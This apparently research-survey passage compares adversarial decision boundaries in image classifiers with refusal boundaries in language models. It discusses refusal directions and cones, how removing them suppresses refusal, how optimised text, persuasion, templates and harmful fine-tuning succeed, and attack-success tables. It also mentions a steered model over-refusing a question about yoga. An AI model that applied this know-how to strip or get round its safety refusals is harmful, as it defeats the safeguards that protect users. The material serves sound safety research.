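In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made on an ensemble of ten convolutional networks also affect people. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations reduced accuracy more than upside-down copies of them did, so the loss wasn't just an effect of the added noise. When the image matched neither label, participants tended to choose the one that the perturbation favoured.

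The earlier experiment used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, and gave participants almost no time to look. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller budgets with no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even at a budget of 2/255.

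The effect was small, and a slight preference in a forced choice is much weaker than mistaking a vase for a cat. The result suggests that perturbations contain some patterns to which people are also sensitive, as one might expect from the work on non-robust features, but it doesn't show that people have a decision boundary as close to ordinary images as networks do. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images more than to the details of any network's architecture.

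### Findings by type of model

The table lists findings first made mainly in convolutional networks. The last column covers only the studies discussed here, and a dash means there is no entry.

| Finding | Tested and held | Tested and failed | Untested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary lies close to most ordinary images | Vision transformers, fully connected networks, most Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, tree ensembles | Nearest-neighbour classifiers on CIFAR-10 training images; in part, large convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on MNIST | — |
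| The representation moves almost straight when the image does | DeiT-Ti trained to imitate a convolutional network | ViT-B/16, Swin-T, and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kolmogorov-Arnold networks |
| The boundary is flat in most directions and curved in a few | — | — | Vision transformers, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks |
| Adversarial training improves accuracy under attack | Vision transformers, boosted trees | — | — |
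| Adversarial training straightens the representation of video | Vision transformers that recognise objects | Segmentation networks | Kolmogorov-Arnold networks |
| The boundary's volume near training images is lowest around the best accuracy | Fully connected networks on MNIST | Fully connected networks on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks |
| Perturbations made for one neural network affect other classifiers | Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, decision trees; people, slightly | — | — |

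## What corresponds to a decision boundary in a language model?

An image classifier's input can change by any small amount, and its output is one label from a short list. Neither is true of a language model, so researchers have to decide what counts as a small change to the input and what counts as a different output before they can look for its decision boundary.

### Text has no small steps

An attacker can change a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51, but can change a prompt only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens. As a result, there may be no prompt at which two outputs tie exactly. In that case, the boundary lies between prompts, and researchers can only find pairs of prompts on either side of it.

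It's also hard to say how far apart two prompts are. Inserting "not" changes a sentence by one token and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning. If no pixel in a photograph changes by more than 8/255 (an L∞ budget), the photograph still shows the same thing, but limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't ensure that a text keeps its meaning. The model converts tokens to vectors, and distances between those can be measured, but most points in that vector space don't correspond to any text.

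The output is open-ended too. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, estimate that a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion weights has about 10¹⁶⁹⁷⁹⁰ possible outputs. They treat each complete answer as a class, so a prompt x lies on the boundary when its two most likely answers, y₁ and y₂, are equally probable. They measure how far the prompt is from such a tie with

Φ(x) = ( log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x) )²

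Φ is about 0.16 if the two answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and zero if they are tied. It compares probabilities rather than inputs, so it isn't a margin.

Nobody can check every possible answer, so Liang and colleagues sample some and compare the two most likely ones in the sample. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 10,000 samples kept the error in Φ below 64 with 90% confidence, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. That is a large error when the two answers are nearly tied. If the true value is 0, an estimate of 64 would imply that one answer is about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

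This definition also counts ties that hardly matter, such as one between two wordings of the same refusal. If a model gives three differently worded refusals with probability 0.2 each and one answer that complies with probability 0.4, the most likely single answer complies, but the model refuses 60% of the time.

A more useful boundary is based on a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether it is a refusal. The boundary lies where the probability that the output has this property crosses one half. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt has only one output, and the boundary separates prompts whose output has the property from those whose output does not.

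A low Φ means only that the model's top two answers are close to a tie. Both may be refusals, worded differently, or one may comply. This makes one of Liang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They found that Φ was lower and smoother across harmful prompts after safety training than before, and they take this to mean that broad regions now favour refusal.

### When examples in the prompt set the boundary

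The simplest property to study is a label. When a prompt includes labelled examples, a language model can often label a new input correctly without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If the examples stay fixed, the model acts as an ordinary classifier of the new input, and the boundary between two labels is where their logits are equal.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) uses a linear model in which it's easy to see how the examples set the boundary. Each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the model computes a label-weighted average:

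μ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The score of a new input x is μᵀWx, where W is a matrix learned in training, and the sign of the score gives the label. The boundary is a flat surface, and the examples determine its orientation.

Let W be the identity matrix, and let the prompt contain (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Then μ is (1, 0), and the new input (1, −0.8) scores 1, so its label is +1. A third example, (0, 3) with label +1, changes μ to (0.67, 1). The same input now scores −0.13, so its label changes to −1. The extra example moves the boundary much as a poisoned training example would, although W hasn't changed.

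The boundaries of real language models are much less regular. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave several models labeled pairs of numbers, then asked them to label each of 2,500 points on a grid. The open models had 1.3 billion to 13 billion weights, and the closed ones included GPT-4o. In one task, a straight line separated the two classes. A support vector machine produced a smooth boundary from few examples, but every language model's regions were fragmented, even with 128 examples.

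More examples usually raised accuracy but didn't remove the fragments. The boundary also changed when the researchers shuffled the same 32 examples or swapped the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". Storing the weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed the model's labels for points it had been most uncertain about. An attacker who controls the examples, or only their order, can therefore move this boundary without changing the weights or the new input.

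Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 other small classification tasks smoothed its boundary, but fine-tuning it on the 128 examples didn't. The smoothing occurred only when fine-tuning changed the attention layers or the input embeddings, and not just the final layer. A model fine-tuned only on tasks where a straight line separates the classes also drew smoother boundaries on tasks where a curve separates them and on tasks with three or four classes. Adding examples where the model was least certain helped more than adding random ones.

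The fragments may partly come from the way language models process numbers. Coordinates appear in the prompt as text, and neighbouring values such as 39 and 40 share no digits. Boundaries became smoother when Zhao and colleagues gave a Llama model a new input layer for raw numbers and trained it, but the improvement may come as much from the training as from the number format.

Small transformers trained from scratch on such tasks also learned smooth boundaries, so the architecture alone doesn't produce fragmented ones. Later theory has concentrated on small models of this kind. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that they may classify by kernel gradient descent, a method that gives more weight to examples similar to the new input. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) derives the rule these transformers use to update their answer from layer to layer. A large model trained on general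 text may use its examples quite differently.

All of this evidence concerns problems with two input numbers. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover extended the test to six sets of real sentences, but they reduced each sentence to two coordinates and put those in the prompt instead. We can therefore learn little about boundaries between texts from their result.

### A single direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse harmful ones, so refusal is another natural yes-or-no property. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of 128 harmless requests from that of 128 harmful ones. Let r be this difference, scaled to length one. If refusal depended only on the position of a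 representation h along r, the boundary would be the flat surface

r · h = t

for some threshold t.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether r affects what the models do. Removing the component along r made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and adding r made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component barely changed most models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the drop in refusals didn't come from damage to the models as a whole.

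These experiments don't locate t or measure how far ordinary requests are from the boundary. Removing the component sets every request's position along r to zero, a much cruder change than moving one request just past a threshold. Arditi and colleagues also caution that r may represent something like "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, adds that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated the result in English.

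### Several directions, or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found whole cones of them, where a cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ at least zero and not all zero

of perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ. They looked for cones in which adding any direction makes the model refuse and removing any direction makes it answer harmful requests. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models all had such cones with up to five dimensions, though some directions worked poorly in the larger cones.

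A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that the boundary is curved, because adding any vector that overlaps positively with w would move a representation towards refusal even if the boundary were flat and perpendicular to w. A flat boundary explains the effects of removing a direction less easily. If a representation points along w, and five mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.45 with w, removing one of them lowers the refusal score by only 0.45², or 20%. That changes the answer only if the request was already near the boundary. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the real experiments remove the direction at every layer and the effects can build up.

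Perpendicular directions can also affect one another, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter standard, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally strong in the representation at every layer. They trained directions to meet this standard, and several still affected refusal more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction.

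This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the number is uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised every direction for the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding additional distinct directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. Yet pushing a model along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core set of features shared by all refusals, with other features affecting their style. If so, a single direction could control refusal fairly well without being the whole mechanism.

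### What changes when an attack succeeds?

An attack might succeed because the model's representation no longer marks the request as harmful, or the model might answer even though the representation still does. Arditi and colleagues' experiment couldn't distinguish these cases. They appended a piece of optimised text, which makes Qwen 1.8B comply, to 128 harmful requests. The component along r fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length left it high. Attention heads that contribute strongly to this component also shifted their attention from the request to the added text.

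However, r came from harmful requests, which the models usually refuse, and harmless ones, which they usually answer, so r could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. The experiment also tested only one attack on one small model.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a group led by a different Zhao, separated the two by adding harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They scored each representation h by

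s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₂ is the average for harmless ones that it answered. A positive score puts h on the harmful or refused side. At the last token of the request, the scores mostly matched whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, they mostly matched whether the model refused.

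The researchers then took harmful requests that three models had answered and scored each request using its last token, averaging over layers. The table gives the percentage that still scored as harmful. The last column covers harmful requests that the model answered without any attack.

| Model | Optimised text added | Persuasive rewording | Request placed in a template | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
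| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

Attacks succeeded in both ways. Optimised text almost always left the request recognisable as harmful, while persuasion moved between 25% and 58% of requests to the harmless side. Persuasive rewording changes what a request appears to ask for, so some of these requests might look less harmful to people too. The dividing line at zero is a convention, and the researchers note that another threshold might suit a given model better.

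These results suggest another interpretation of Arditi and colleagues' experiment. They measured the representation at the end of the whole input, where it mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. An attacked request may resemble harmless ones there because the model answers both.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmfulness and refusal are causally separate by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but this doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm intact, because that direction may favour the word "No" whatever the question is.

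They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This training-time attack therefore moved the boundary between refusing and answering with little change to the representation of harmfulness.

### A probe's boundary and the model's own

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's representations. It has its own decision boundary, and its training does not require that boundary to match the one that determines the model's output.

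Suppose a model represents every harmful request in a dataset as (1, 1) and every harmless one as (−1, −1), and refuses whenever the first number is positive. A probe that uses only the second number classifies every request in the dataset correctly. An attack that changes a harmful request from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) makes the model answer, but the probe still labels the request harmful. If the attack changes it to (1, −1) instead, the probe labels the request harmless and the model still refuses it. Testing on the original dataset can't distinguish the probe's boundary from the model's, because the two numbers are always equal there.

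Differences in topic, length or style can cause the same problem, since attack prompts rarely read like ordinary requests. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could tell attack prompts from benign ones inside many kinds of model, including base models, a Llama model whose refusal mechanism others had disabled, and Mamba2, which uses state-space layers instead of attention. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so a separation there is unlikely to be a refusal boundary. Kadali and Papalexakis don't take separability as evidence that a layer causes an attack to succeed.

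They then skipped the layers where attack prompts stood out most. In the Llama model without its refusal mechanism, this blocked 78% of attacks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. The result suggests that those layers matter to the attacks. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so this experiment can't show that the model uses the surface the probe found.

Changing a representation along one direction is a more specific test, and it gives stronger evidence for the refusal direction than probe accuracy alone. But the direction may still overlap with unrelated features because of superposition. It may also fail in other models, as Gupta and colleagues' attacks on representations mostly did.

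### Are larger models harder to attack?

Arditi and colleagues report attack success rates for two families of chat model on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The dash marks a missing result.

| Model | No attack | Attacks written by people | Text optimised for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
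| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | — |

Model size had little consistent effect on vulnerability within a family. Llama 2 70B was about as vulnerable to optimised text as Llama 2 7B, and attacks written by people worked better on larger Qwen models. Vulnerability differed much more between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. However, the table includes at most three sizes per family, too few to establish a trend, and the models date from 2023.

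Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, who didn't measure resistance to attack, found that larger models tended to classify more accurately from examples but didn't have smoother boundaries. Among the transformers they trained from scratch, which had 0.1 million to 9.7 million weights, the smaller ones generalised better.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models seemed to support refusal cones with more dimensions, possibly because their representations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model). More directions might give an attacker with access to the weights more options, but this is weak evidence about attacks through text.

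### Which image findings have a counterpart?

The table pairs findings from image classifiers with the closest tests in the language-model studies above.

| Finding in image classifiers | Closest test in language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised perturbations work where random noise fails | Optimised text suppressed the refusal component in Qwen 1.8B, and random text didn't | The test had no measure of distance between prompts |
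| One perturbation can fool a network on many images | One piece of text made Qwen 1.8B comply with many requests | Nobody tested whether curvature explains it |
| The boundary is close in dozens of perpendicular directions | Refusal cones have up to five dimensions | The directions are in the representation, not the input |
| A few altered training examples can move the boundary | Fine-tuning on as few as 50 harmful examples made models comply more often | The study tracked refusals and representations, not distances |

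These studies didn't test for several of the main image findings. None of them measured a margin between texts or the curvature of a refusal boundary, and none tested whether errors under random changes predict the distance to the nearest successful attack, or whether adversarial training moves the boundary away from ordinary requests. Each of these measurements needs an agreed way to measure distance between inputs. A norm on the representation could provide one, but it would measure how far the model's activations move, not how much an attacker has to change the text.
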